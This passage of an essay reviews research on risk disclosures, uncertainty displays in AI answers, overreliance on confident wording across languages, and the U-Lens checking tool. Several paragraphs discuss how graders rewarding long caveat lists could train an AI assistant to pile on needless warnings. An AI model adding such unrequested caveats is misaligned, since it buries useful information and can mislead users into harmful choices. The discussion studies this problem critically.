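Risk factor sections in corporate filings seem to contain more than the boilerplate critics complain about. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that investors used the information. But the sections may have become less useful after the financial crisis. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang's *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* found that investors reacted to them less than before. Between 2006 and 2011, companies added words faster than they added specific details.

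Companies may keep writing boilerplate because it protects them, although the law asks for specific warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company had adequately warned investors. Judges were less likely to find longer and less specific warnings inadequate. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its list of risks extended "beyond eight pages". A vague warning also covers more possible problems, so investors have a harder time claiming that the company left something out.

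The SEC was less likely to write to companies about their risk sections when those sections used phrases common in their industry. In a sample of 200 such letters, it asked companies to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only 7. This gives companies a reason to list every possible risk. Graders who reward long lists of caveats could similarly teach an AI assistant to list every uncertainty.

### Showing readers where an answer is uncertain

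An AI system can display its uncertainty about a whole answer or about particular parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these approaches with 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words the model had generated with less confidence.

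| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the small differences between the groups could be due to chance. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, although the AI was wrong half the time. The scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers but less likely to check them. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up.

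These results give reason not to assume that more information about uncertainty makes readers more cautious, but they don't show that uncertainty displays can't work. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which are often too confident about wrong answers, and no display can direct readers to errors that the estimates miss. The levels of detail also differed in design and in their method of estimating uncertainty, so the coloured words or the diagram may have mattered as much as the amount of detail.

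The reason given for uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on an AI. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Some were told that the prediction was uncertain because the data are random, and others that the model's knowledge is limited. Both explanations made people rely on the AI less than they did with no uncertainty information, and the randomness explanation reduced reliance more.

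That is arguably the wrong way round. If medical bills vary unpredictably, people's own guesses are subject to the same randomness, so they gain little by rejecting the AI's prediction. If the model lacks knowledge, a person or another source might do better. The shop owner could make the same mistake with late parcels by trusting a hunch over the carrier's average after a warning that deliveries on the route vary from week to week. A warning that the carrier's figures leave out rural routes would be a good reason to look elsewhere. An assistant can help by saying whether the user could reduce the uncertainty.

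### How far readers trust confident wording

Most answers express uncertainty in words, and the same words can have different effects in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw hard trivia questions in both their languages, each followed by the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer, without seeing it, or look the answer up.

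Rathi and colleagues also asked models thousands of exam questions in each language, with instructions to include an expression of confidence. They then multiplied two rates: how often people relied on strongly confident wording, and how often the model was wrong when it used such wording. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
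| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but this did not necessarily make it safer, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Perhaps this is because hedges are a normal part of polite speech in Japanese and so, like boilerplate, convey less doubt. A developer who adjusted an assistant's hedges using only English speakers could therefore misjudge their effect in other languages.

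The bottom row of the table covers only confidently worded answers, so it doesn't show the overall risk in each language. GPT-4o used confident wording less often in Japanese, which lowers that risk, while people's trust in hedged answers raises it. The models date from 2024 and later ones may make fewer errors, so the finding about readers is more likely to last. Rathi and colleagues add that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, which is a concern because models give most of their wrong answers without a hedge.

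### Helping readers decide what to check

Readers of a long answer can't check everything in it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 regular users of AI read long answers and explain their doubts. Exact dates, names and numbers often made them suspicious, as did vague explanations. They didn't try to settle every doubt. One said that if a point didn't much affect understanding of the text, it was enough to remember that it was uncertain. The participants wanted the system to start by showing the parts most worth checking and to give details only on request.

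U-Lens is a reading tool based on these findings. It marks doubtful details in the answer and ranks them in a list beside it. When the reader selects one, the tool shows what might be wrong and how to check it, such as a note that the answer may mix up two places and a suggestion to search the web. Each detail's score is one minus the estimated probability that evidence supports it. The tool also marks statements that seem to conflict with each other.

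Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people each used both displays, on different answers. They had to prepare an answer for a teammate and could check only five statements.

| Average per person | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checks spent on statements with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
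| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgments about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. Both displays used the same method to estimate support, so U-Lens's advantage probably came mostly from ranking the doubts and showing exactly what was doubtful. Participants chose the tool's main suggestion for how to check in only 48% of cases, so they weren't simply obeying it.

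Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks could break up their reading or make them overlook the rest of the text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Another spent extra time looking for problems the tool might have missed. When a tool marks some doubts, readers may assume that everything else is safe, so errors it misses could become harder for them to find. The published results include counts of wasted checks but not of errors that readers overlooked in unmarked text, so the size of this problem is unclear.

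U-Lens also ranks details by how likely they are to be wrong, not by how much an error would matter. This is a reasonable substitute when a teammate needs a reliable text, but when someone is making a decision, it could rank a doubtful birthplace above a slightly less doubtful drug dose. Multiplying each probability by the harm an error would do would improve the ranking, though it would still fail in cases like the wedding dress.

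### From alerts and filings to conversation

The hospital software raised false alarms partly because it had too little information about the patient. An AI assistant should be able to avoid some false alarms by asking, for example, whether the user takes a particular medicine, and leaving out the warning if it doesn't apply. One question may replace several caveats, so it is worth asking even if the user finds it slightly annoying.

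Ignoring a warning is more dangerous when the reader knows less than the writer. Doctors often override an alert because they have information that the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the same drugs safely before. Someone who asks an assistant about two medicines may not have that kind of information and can't easily tell a false warning from a real one. Some users will ignore both, while others may stop taking a drug they need. False warnings could therefore do more harm in conversation than in a hospital, where they usually take up only a few seconds of a doctor's time.

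The evidence from share prices applies less well to AI assistants. A warning in an annual report can move the price even if only a few professional investors read it, and everyone who trades afterwards benefits from their work. Nobody reads an assistant's caveats on the user's behalf, so a caveat that the user skips has no effect. The results for individual analysts are a better guide, though analysts, unlike most users, are paid to read carefully.

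Developers also find it harder than hospitals do to see when a warning is ignored. A doctor has to dismiss an alert, which leaves a record, but a user can skip a caveat without leaving one. An agent's requests for approval are closer to hospital alerts because the user has to respond. A developer could count how often users approve, but a rate of 95% would be as ambiguous as a high override rate, since most of the agent's proposals may deserve approval. A trial with volunteers could test whether users approve requests without checking them, by including a few proposals that a careful person should refuse and varying the number of routine requests that come first.
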